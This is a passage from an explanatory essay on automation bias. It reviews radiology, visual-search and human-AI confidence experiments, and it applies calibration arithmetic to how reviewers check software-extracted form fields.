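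Twelve of the X-rays had a lesion but no box anywhere. These counts are calculated from the published percentages:

| | Lesions found without boxes | Lesions found with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Total | 20 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

The total loss was small, but two radiologists improved slightly and one lost three quarters of the lesions. Radiologist 2 seems to have almost always followed the boxes, despite knowing that the software missed one lesion in five. With the boxes shown, this reader found 99% of correctly boxed lesions and cleared only 2 of 12 healthy images with a false box, compared with 7 of 12 without them.

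Radiologist 2 also looked at more of the lungs on the correctly marked images, 53% compared with 47%. The eye-tracking analysis leaves out the unmarked lesions, so it can't show what this reader did there. Still, a reader can evidently look at more of an image while relying almost completely on the marks, and a company that records where reviewers look could easily mistake the wider coverage for careful checking.

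### CAD in clinical use

Screening records can show whether CAD helped overall, but not which cancers it left unmarked. The medical digest NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 US centres, 25 of which used CAD. At the centres that adopted it, the detection rate did not change, but specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. NEJM Clinician also summarises an earlier study of 43 centres, in which specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after centres introduced CAD, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer.

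Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared screening with and without CAD in another large set of US records and found no improvement in accuracy with CAD. Radiologists who read both with and without CAD detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

As in the transcript experiments, the overall catch rate could stay the same even if radiologists caught more of the marked cancers and fewer of the unmarked ones. The records are clearer about false marks, and radiologists evidently acted on some of them.

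### Stopping the search early

In medical images, it is hard to separate the effect of a mark from how hard the lesion is to find. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, used artificial images instead. They asked 163 people, nearly all recruited online, to look for a rotated T among rotated Ls on a background that resembled breast tissue. Each image had 12 letters, and a third of the images contained a T.

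One group saw no cues. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter in every image that contained a T, and in half of the images that didn't. When an image contained a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Participants knew only that the circles were sometimes right. The images were otherwise identical, so the unmarked targets were no harder than the rest.

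| | No circles | Circle on 25% of targets | Circle on 75% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, when circled | | 84% | 89% |
| Found, when another letter was circled | | 62% | 42% |
| Found, all targets | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Average time on images with a circle but no target | | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Average time on images with neither | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

The group with the reliable circles did best overall but found only 42% of the targets when the circle was in the wrong place. Correctly placed circles raised the share of targets they found by 26 points, and misplaced circles lowered it by 21. The circles clearly helped overall, because their recall was 75%, well above the break-even recall of 45%. But the quarter of targets that had no circle made up nearly two thirds of those that participants missed.

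The less reliable circles didn't measurably reduce how often participants found uncircled targets. Participants looked at the circled letter first, and found circled targets faster than people without circles did, but then searched the rest. Better software therefore leaves fewer targets unmarked but makes people less likely to find each one. A company that improves its extraction model can't assume that reviewers will keep catching the same share of the remaining high-confidence errors.

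The last row of the table is close to the test proposed earlier for review screens, a page where flagging is on but nothing has a flag. On images without a circle, people who were used to reliable circles gave up about 0.8 seconds sooner than people without circles. With a circle present, they stopped another quarter of a second sooner. Most of the early quitting therefore seems to come from what people had learned to expect, and only a little from the circle itself. The lack of targets in images without a circle probably doesn't explain it, because those images had no targets for the group with unreliable circles either, and that group didn't hurry. It does mean that the test can compare only search times, not catch rates.

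Moher and colleagues describe an earlier study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) that used a similar task with eye tracking. People looked at less of the display when it had CAD-style marks, and they were more likely to miss a target if a mark was on something else. Moher and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which wrong marks caused fewer errors when people were told to ignore the marks entirely, but the marks still influenced them. Warnings can probably help reviewers too, but they aren't a complete remedy.

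### Unexpected objects and wrong cues

In military research, the unmarked target is often more important than the marked ones. Yeh, Wickens and colleagues gave soldiers cues to enemy targets, either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports that the arrow helped more than the hand-held display when it was right but did more harm when it was wrong. The headset cues also made soldiers less likely to detect other high-priority threats that had no cue.

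Later experiments have reproduced this only in part. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), a Flinders University thesis, participants played a video game in which they clicked on any threat they saw. The software could mark the common threats but never the rare one. In the first experiment, where the rare threat appeared repeatedly, there was a trend towards missing it when the common threats were cued, but no clear effect. In the second, where it appeared only once for each person, more people missed it with cues than without, even when the cues were uninformative. In a virtual-reality version, informative cues again led to more misses, but people with uninformative cues did about as well as those with none. *Enhancing visual search performance*, a dissertation with three further experiments, also reports only a trend towards missing an uncued, high-priority target.

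Warden and colleagues' own experiment tested a different failure. Fifty-six students studied a picture of an object for five seconds and then looked for it among 48 similar objects in a room. The headset showed an arrow pointing at the object, a map with its position, a picture of it, or no cue. For half of the students, 17% of the cues were wrong. In those cases, the target was missing from the room and the arrow pointed at a lookalike, so the right response was to report the target absent.

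The students knew that the cues could be wrong. Accuracy with the arrow was 89% when the arrow was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. The headset's arrow had already led students to the object, so they failed because they did not compare it closely enough with what they remembered. Those who accepted the wrong object took about 11 seconds on average, compared with about 41 seconds for those who rejected it.

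The picture let the students compare the object with a visible original, which probably explains some of its advantage. But it didn't show where to look, so they had to search the room and took longer than with no cue. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the arrow and the picture is too large to be due to chance.

### From images to forms

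A reviewer catches an error on a form by comparing the value with the document and noticing that they differ. If c is the chance that the reviewer compares a given field and d is the chance of noticing an error once they do, then

catch rate = c × d.

If a reviewer without flags checks 90% of fields and notices 90% of the errors in them, the reviewer catches 81% of all errors. If adding flags leads the reviewer to check only 60% of unflagged fields, and nothing else changes, the reviewer catches 54% of the errors in those fields.

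In radiology, marks can reduce both factors. A radiologist may never look at the cancer, or may see it and dismiss it because it has no mark. On a form, d should change less, because a reviewer who has read 13 on the screen and 18 on the payslip has little left to judge unless the print is smudged. The danger is that the reviewer never compares the two, which the list of fields does nothing to prevent.

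Findings about how much of an image people look at don't apply well to forms, because a form shows reviewers exactly which fields remain, so they don't have to remember where they have already searched. Distraction by false marks may explain the result for Poller and colleagues' reader, but it should also matter less in a form, where each field has its own line, although a bright flag can still attract attention.

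Early quitting is more likely to carry over to form review. The people in Moher and colleagues' experiment searched less after learning from experience that the circles were usually right, and a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct unflagged values has learned something similar. Quitting also takes less effort on a form than in an image, because one button can confirm every remaining value. Reviewers probably differ from one another, as the radiologists did, so a team average could hide one person who relies entirely on the flags.

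Some extraction errors still require a search. If the software misses a second overtime payment, the form may have no line for it, and only someone who reads the whole payslip will find it. The reviewer also has to search when the software takes the year's total instead of the month's. A review screen that uses the stored coordinates will show that total beside the extracted value, and the two will match. Like Warden and colleagues' arrow, the screen directs the reviewer to a convincing lookalike, so the reviewer also needs to see the column heading.

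The 7-point fall in Taplin and colleagues' study and the 32-point fall in Taib and colleagues' can't be used to estimate losses in form review, because two thirds of the cases in those sets had cancer and readers had to both find and judge each lesion. None of these experiments can show whether skipping a field is more or less common than missing a lesion. But checking is easier to measure on forms than on mammograms, because we know in advance where a careful reviewer should look. An eye tracker can record whether a reviewer's gaze moved from an unflagged value to its place on the payslip, which gives a fairly direct measure of c.

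## Experiments that show a confidence number with each recommendation

A mark on a mammogram or transcript shows people where to look. Someone who sees a confidence number beside a single recommendation is already looking at the item and only has to decide whether to accept it. Reviewers using UiPath's classic screen are in this position for every field they read, because each value has a percentage next to it. Most experiments on such numbers show participants one prediction at a time, often about something they can't look up, such as a stranger's income.

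### Following the score without getting more answers right

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. For each case they made their own prediction, saw some information from a model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

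The researchers varied three things, which made eight groups of nine people. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Half worked with a model that didn't use marital status, and they knew this. Each participant got eight cases from every 10-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%. The model's confidence scores were well calibrated. The model was right in 75% of these cases, and participants on their own were right in 65%.

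Without scores, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With scores, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. This held whether or not they could see the prediction, and knowing that the model lacked a fact made no measurable difference. Another nine participants saw a bar chart of how each fact contributed to the prediction instead of a score. How often they switched was unrelated to the model's confidence.

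Reliance therefore matched the model's reliability better when people saw scores, but their final answers were no more accurate. Some algebra shows why. With two possible answers, a disagreement means that either the person or the model is right. Let a be the model's accuracy in one confidence band, h the person's accuracy, and s the share of disagreements in which the person switches. If people can't tell which disagreements in that band they should give way on, then

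final accuracy = h + s × (a − h).

Changing how often participants follow the model (s) affects final accuracy only if the model's accuracy (a) differs from theirs (h). Zhang and colleagues found that the model was more accurate than participants in every confidence band, with the smallest gap at low confidence. Participants who rejected doubtful advice gained nothing, because they found the same cases hard. At high confidence, following the model more often should have helped a little. If scores raised s by 20 points in the top two bands, and the model was 15 points more accurate there, final accuracy would rise by 3 points in those bands and 1.2 points overall. With 1,440 judgements with scores and 1,440 without, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain.

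A payslip reviewer can compare the value with the image and will then usually be right. In that case h is higher than a, even for fields with high scores, and relying more on high scores lowers accuracy. The lack of improvement in accuracy in the income task is therefore a poor guide to document review, but the extra trust in high scores could well carry over. The income task also offers little evidence on what happens when that trust is misplaced, because a calibrated model would be wrong in about 1.6 of each participant's 16 cases above 80% confidence. That gives fewer than 60 such errors with scores and the same number without.

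### Better and worse advisers

The effect of showing confidence also depends on how good the advice is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or truck. Participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then saw advice from one of three image classifiers and could change their answer. For 69 participants, the screen highlighted only the classifier's top choice. For the other 66, it shaded each category darker or lighter green according to the classifier's confidence in it.

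| Classifier's accuracy | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below the average person's | Down 23% | Up 56% |
| About the same | No significant change | Up 41% |
| Above the average person's | Up 14% | Down 30% |

If 60% of final answers were right without the shading, these changes would lower that figure by about 6 percentage points with the worst classifier and raise it by about 3 with the best.

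People who saw confidence scores changed their answers more often when advised by the weak classifier and less often when advised by the strong one. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people without scores rely on a general impression of how good the classifier is, so they follow a good one even when they are sure of a different answer. With scores, they can keep their own answers when the classifier is unsure. The weak classifier also had the worst calibration, so its shading may have misled people. The experiment can't separate the effects of poor accuracy and poor calibration. Doing so requires studies that vary calibration alone.

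The results are less precise than they look because each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the published analysis adjusts for the amount of distortion, with no mention of differences between people. The shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so some participants may have changed their answer to one of those.

Participants changed their first answer less often when they were confident in it. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people were more likely to take an AI's advice when the AI was confident and they were not. Weighing the two this way is sensible if the person's confidence is independent of the AI's. A reviewer who can plainly see 18 on the payslip should reject a value of 13, even if its confidence score is 0.97.

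### Self-confidence that moves towards the AI's

Working with an AI may influence people's confidence in their own later answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people did the same kind of income task in three rounds of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first and third rounds and with an AI in the second. For each case, they used a slider to give their answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. In the second round, they did this before seeing the AI's prediction and confidence score for that case, so any influence from the AI had to come from earlier cases. The AI was right in 80% of cases and had an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right in about 64%.

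The average distance between participants' confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations in the second round, and was still 0.30 below its starting level in the third. Confidence fell for some people who had been more confident than the AI and rose for some who had been less confident. It made no measurable difference whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while the participant watched.

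Half of the participants learned after every case whether they had been right. In the last round, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been in the first round. Document reviewers are more like the other half, because they seldom learn about errors they missed.

For most participants, moving their confidence towards the AI's made their calibration worse. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to it widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. More accurate people had been slightly more confident in the first round (a correlation of 0.17, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in confidence), and this relationship was no longer significant in the later rounds. This is weak evidence that the relationship disappeared, because a fall from 0.17 to 0.06 could easily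 be chance.

The experiment also had no group that worked alone throughout and none that saw the AI's predictions without its scores, so practice or the predictions themselves may have caused some of the change.

If the scores did cause it, a reviewer becomes less useful as an independent check. Reviewers catch errors the software is confident about partly because they have doubts it doesn't share. Someone who is uneasy about one value in ten will recheck some unflagged fields, and a few of those will be wrong. If months of scores around 0.97 make the same reviewer more certain in general, they will recheck fewer fields without having become any better at reading payslips. Li and colleagues measured average confidence, so their results don't show that people became sure of the same individual cases as the AI. It would be worse if they did, because the reviewer's remaining doubts would mainly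 be about fields that are already flagged.

Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration relied on it less. They rejected more of its right answers but also accepted fewer of its wrong ones, probably because they trusted their own first answers. On a review screen the value is already filled in, so a reviewer may never form a first answer.

### Anchoring and extra time

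A value that is already on the screen can act as an anchor, which means that people stay too close to it when they make their own judgement. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe this with a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give each source of evidence too much or too little weight. If a reviewer considers 18 and 13 hours of overtime equally likely at first, the rule becomes

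odds of 18 over 13 = (odds from the document)^α × (odds from the software)^β.

A reviewer who weighs the evidence correctly has α and β equal to 1, while an anchored reviewer has β greater than 1. Suppose a glance at a smudged digit favours 18 by 9 to 1, but the software's output favours 13 by 20 to 1. Accepting 13 is then reasonable. A closer look might favour 18 by 100 to 1, so that the combined evidence favours 18 by 5 to 1. But if β is 2, the software's output counts as 400 to 1, and the reviewer wrongly keeps 13 even after the closer look. Extra time can correct a hasty reading, but a strongly anchored reviewer needs much clearer evidence to change the value.

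In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction shown from the start. Participants believed the AI was 85% accurate. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, much as a company might seed errors among extracted fields. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

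The second experiment is the nearest test of deliberately moving effort from high-confidence items to low-confidence ones. It had 479 participants and 40 cases, and the AI's confidence was below 0.75 in half of them. Participants saw three useful facts about each student that the AI didn't have. One group worked without the AI, and the others had different time limits with the same average:

| Group | Seconds per case | Right, all cases | Right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
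|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by AI confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by AI confidence, with a label | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The label told participants whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong with low confidence, people who had 25 seconds and no AI did 24 points better than people who had 25 seconds and the AI's prediction. Extra time alone recovered about 1 of those 24 points, and extra time with the label recovered about 7, a significant improvement. But no group had the label without extra time, so the label may account for most of that improvement.

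Participants gained little overall. The AI was right in 60% of all cases and 70% of the high-confidence ones, so it must have been wrong in about 10 low-confidence and 6 high-confidence cases. A 7.4-point gain on 10 of the 40 cases would raise total accuracy by about 1.9 points. The actual difference from the equal-time group was 0.4 points, so the labelled group did slightly worse on the remaining cases, though a difference this small could be chance.

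Those 6 high-confidence errors correspond to unflagged errors on a review screen. Rastogi and colleagues report similar results for all the groups with AI on every type of case except the low-confidence errors, so cutting the time for high-confidence cases did not obviously reduce accuracy. However, people without the AI got only 29.8% of these cases right even with 25 seconds, so accuracy had little room to fall. On a payslip, reviewers who look carefully catch nearly every misread number, so giving them less time to look could reduce accuracy far more.

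Participants who had less time when the AI was more confident, but saw no confidence label, agreed with it in 84% of high-confidence cases, compared with 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups. The researchers had expected less time to increase agreement. They suggest that long waits on the AI's weakest predictions made it seem worse than it was, so participants came to distrust it. If so, reviewers can draw conclusions about the AI from how a company divides their time, even when it hides the scores.

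### The cut-offs people invent

The label in that experiment told participants whether a case was low or high confidence, but people who see only a number have to decide for themselves what counts as low. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had 181 people answer 60 multiple-choice exam questions in one of several versions of the task, with about 20 people in each. The versions with confidence scores highlighted a language model's answer and showed a confidence percentage. Participants tended to follow the model more when an informative score was higher, and they largely disregarded scores the researchers had generated at random. Scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy, though the researchers call this result preliminary.

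Participants received no threshold, and some described setting their own. One became "very skeptical" below 50%. Another investigated answers below 45% and said of those above it, "I would automatically agree to its prediction", with a few exceptions. A third was comfortable with anything above 40%. Others also considered their own knowledge. One relied on the model at any confidence level when they had no idea of the answer, and another overruled it when its confidence was low and they thought they knew better.

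These are selected comments, so they can't show how common each rule was. People's accounts of their own decisions may also differ from what they did. But the rules make some sense for an exam. If a question has four options, a 45% chance of being right is much better than the 25% chance from guessing, so someone who knows nothing about the subject should accept the recommendation.

The same cut-off would be a very poor choice for payslips, where checking the image usually takes little effort and a score of 0.45 is extremely low. A reviewer who applied it to GPT-4o's stated confidence in Kumar's invoice test would have caught none of the errors. A screen that shows percentages without marking a threshold lets each reviewer choose one, so two people doing the same job may check very different fields. The company won't know these thresholds unless it asks the reviewers or records which fields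 each one opens.

### One judgement per screen

An experiment with one recommendation at a time can test whether people accept a wrong answer because its score is high, but not whether they neglect one field because another has a low score, since there is no other field. In the earlier formula, catch rate = c × d, these experiments keep c (whether the person looks) close to 1 and measure only d (whether the person then notices the error).

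Some of these experiments set a minimum time per case. Participants in the income task by Zhang and colleagues had to wait 10 seconds before submitting a prediction, and those in the exam study had to spend at least 10 seconds on each question. At that pace, the 900 unflagged fields in the example batch would take two and a half hours. Rastogi and colleagues gave participants more time on some cases and less on others. Because the researchers set these times, their results show what can happen when time is reallocated, but not whether people would reallocate it themselves when they see a low score.

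Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) used longer texts, which makes their study somewhat closer to document review. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, they asked 30 people whether medical articles belonged to topics that software had assigned. Each person judged 12 articles with a confidence score and optional highlighting of the sentences that had most influenced the software, and 12 without either. Half of the topics in each set were wrong. Participants viewed the system more favourably with the extra features but didn't judge the topics more accurately. Reviewers' approval of a confidence display is therefore poor evidence that it helps them find errors.

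Readers can focus on only part of one of these articles, and Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting led people to overlook the rest of a text. But their own highlights marked evidence for the software's answer, unlike a flag, which marks doubt about it. If the software chose the wrong topic, someone who read only the highlighted sentences would see the strongest evidence for that topic and could miss the sentence that contradicted it.

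On a full review screen, a number beside every field could in principle narrow reviewers' attention less than flags do. Reviewers can see that 0.91 is less certain than 0.99, whereas with a flag threshold of 0.9, both fields would go unflagged. But a reviewer who picks a cut-off and skips everything above it is using the numbers as flags. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to put many scored fields on one page and let people decide how to divide their time between them.

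## How calibration affects reviewers' accuracy

A reviewer who skips every field with a confidence score above 0.9 will miss more errors if the software's scores are too high. Recalibrating the scores changes which fields the reviewer checks, even though it doesn't make the scores better at separating correct fields from incorrect ones. If the screen shows only flags, the same recalibration may not change what the reviewer checks.

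### One batch with two sets of scores

Suppose the example batch has only four distinct scores. Recalibration replaces each score with the share of extracted values with that score that are correct. This lowers some scores but keeps their order.

| Fields | Wrong | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.955 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.625 |

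Which fields the screen flags depends on discrimination and the threshold, not on calibration. With the original scores, a threshold of 0.96 flags the bottom two groups, which contain 100 fields and 24 errors. With the calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.90 flags the same 100 fields, so the reviewer sees an identical screen. If the company recalibrates but leaves the threshold at 0.96, the screen flags 300 fields with 33 errors. The company could get the same flags without recalibrating by raising the original threshold to 0.98.

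When reviewers see the scores as numbers, calibration can change which fields they check. A reviewer who checks every field below 0.9 would open 40 fields with the original scores and could find 15 errors. With the calibrated scores, they would open 100 fields and could find 24. Yet the original scores have an ECE of only 0.018, because most fields are in the top group, where the score is accurate. UiPath's colours also depend on calibration, because their boundaries are fixed. All four original scores would appear in light green, but with the calibrated scores the 100 doubtful fields would appear in yellow. Only a reviewer who starts with the lowest score and works upwards until time runs out would check the same fields either way.

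This argument applies when all fields get the same correction. Correcting different kinds of field separately can change the order of values by score, which can improve the flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 values that all scored 0.9, 95% of the amounts and 70% of the addresses were right. Calibrating the two separately gives scores of 0.95 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.9, which flagged nothing before, now flags the 200 addresses, which contain 60 of the 100 errors.

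### Scores that are 10 points too high or too low

Real reviewers might notice that the confidence scores are wrong and adjust for it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the condition.

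The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 for each level of confidence. After 10 practice photographs, they said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then judged 30 more photographs without learning whether they were right. In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same task, but during practice they read a statement about which kind of AI they had and learned after each photograph whether they had been right.

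| | AI too unsure (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | AI too sure (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the miscalibration, no help | 29% | | 26% |
| Recognised the miscalibration, with help | 76% | | 74% |
| Advice adopted, no help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Advice adopted, with help | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice, no help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice, with help | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

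Without help, participants were no better at recognising miscalibration than if they had guessed among the three answers, which would be right a third of the time. Most thought the scores were about right. The study's rate of misuse (following wrong advice) was 41% with the inflated scores and 28% with the calibrated ones. Its rate of disuse (rejecting right advice) was 83% with the low scores and 73% with the calibrated ones. Participants adopted 57% of the calibrated AI's advice, which would be impossible if these rates were simple shares of all wrong and all right advice, so only the differences between groups are informative.

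With help, most participants recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, which roughly cancelled out. Participants in both miscalibrated groups also trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI much as they judge a colleague, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

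The wording of the statement may also have made people overcorrect. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A participant who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80% would estimate the AI's accuracy at 60%, below what people achieved alone. This can't explain the other group's results, because their example was an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have made them follow the AI's advice more.

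The help combined the statement and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison between experiments is also weaker than the comparisons within each one, because the researchers ran the experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them. Still, a note on the review screen warning that scores tend to be too high looks like a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

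### Learning from feedback

People can learn to correct shifted scores if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with a confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were in fact equally common, so the score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants got feedback after each of the 50 trials.

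For one group, scores for right answers centred on about 73% and scores for wrong ones on about 27%. The researchers raised both sets of scores for a second group, to about 88% and 50%, and lowered both for a third, to about 50% and 12%. These shifts have the same form as the recalibration in the example batch. They don't affect how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, but they move the best cut-off from 50% to about 75% for the second group and 25% for the third.

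Participants with the inflated scores judged 55% of the first ten trials correctly and 87% of the last ten. The other two groups ended at 86% and 88%, so by then the shifts in scores hardly affected accuracy. A fourth group had reversed scores, where a high number meant the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them were still at or below 60% over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

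Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If c is the displayed score and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Someone who takes the score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. People lower b if they learn that all the scores are too high, and move w towards 0 if they learn that the scores carry little information. On average, participants seem to have started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they read a score of 50% as about 65%. At those values, a new reviewer would read the score of 0.97 for the misread overtime as about 95%.

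Document reviewers have much less to learn from than the participants in this experiment, who saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes and found out about all of them. In the example batch, a reviewer would need to read about 625 fields to meet 25 errors, or about 1,400 if they read only unflagged fields. Reviewers also seldom learn about the errors they miss, so experience can strengthen their trust in scores that are too high. The experiment's scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Learning would presumably be slower with noisier scores.

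### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, but it is only partly about calibration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people without advice had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

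The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice was calibrated for eight puzzles and miscalibrated for seven, and it had medium confidence for the other five.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
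| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Automation bias (following wrong advice) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias (rejecting right advice) | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Perceived usefulness, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people made good use of the advice. Each of the two biases is the ratio of the odds of a harmful response to the odds of a helpful one. A conservatism bias above 1 means that people whose first answer was wrong kept a wrong answer more often than they switched to the AI's correct one.

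Calibration is a property of a set of scores, however, not of a single answer. Even a well-calibrated system makes some errors with high confidence, and this study would count each of them as miscalibrated. Sorting the puzzles this way meant that the researchers compared a set in which the labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly with a set in which the labels were exactly backwards. Rescaling could not turn either set into the other. The 18-point difference therefore mainly reflects discrimination, and companies should not expect to get it by recalibrating their scores.

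The difference in automation bias between the two sets reflects the effect of the labels. All wrong advice in the miscalibrated set had a high-confidence label, so the automation bias for that set, 0.46, is the same as for high-confidence advice. The figure for the calibrated set, 0.14, is likewise the same as for low-confidence advice. People followed the labels, although across all the puzzles with a high or low label, the labels matched whether the advice was correct in only 8 cases out of 15. They also rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points more useful than low-confidence advice, five times the difference in ratings between the two sets.

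Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies randomise the order and use probabilistic calibration.

### Percentages and frequencies

Calibrated scores might help more if people understood them better. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin images showed cancer. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, which was right for 12 of the images, and could change their answer. One group saw no score, one saw the model's raw score as a percentage, one saw the calibrated score, and one saw the calibrated score as a frequency.

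For one benign image, the raw score was 82% and the calibrated score was 72%. In the frequency version, the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign. This wording is more complicated than the "out of ten" wording in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income task.

When participants disagreed with the AI, those who saw frequencies switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher. In the other three groups, switching had no measurable relationship with the AI's confidence. When participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, those who saw frequencies became an average of 2.5 points less sure of themselves, while those who saw no score became 13.3 points surer. But participants did not find the frequencies significantly easier to understand.

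No format reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong and participants had first answered correctly, they switched to the wrong answer in 8 of 18 cases without a score, 12 of 24 with the raw score, 14 of 23 with the calibrated score and 12 of 21 with the frequency. With so few cases, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Calibration also lowered the scores by only about 8 points on average, which Cao and colleagues suggest may have been too little to change behaviour. But Li and colleagues found clear effects from a 10-point shift, with more than three times as many people per condition and twice as many decisions per person.

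The benefit of frequencies could also come from the particular numbers used. The format multiplies the score by itself, since 51 is about 72% of 72. When the score falls from 90% to 70%, the last number on the screen falls from 81 to 49, so participants saw a difference of 32 instead of 20. They may have responded to the larger contrast rather than to the idea of counting cases. A fairer test would compare "72%" with "72 out of 100". On a payslip, the format would show the misread overtime as 94 right values out of 97, which would barely warn a reviewer.

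### Calibrated scores that conflict with the reviewer's own confidence

Even perfectly calibrated scores that people understand may not lead to the best decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this for decisions with two options in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when either their own confidence or the AI's rises and the other stays the same. They show that in some cases, anyone who follows this rule must make worse decisions than the available information allows.

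In an invented example, a reviewer decides whether the value in each of 1,000 difficult fields is correct before seeing the software's score. The reviewer's confidence is either low or high, and the score is either 0.40 or 0.75.

| Reviewer's confidence that the value is right | Score 0.40 | Score 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 fields, 15% right | 300 fields, 90% right |
| High | 200 fields, 90% right | 100 fields, 30% right |

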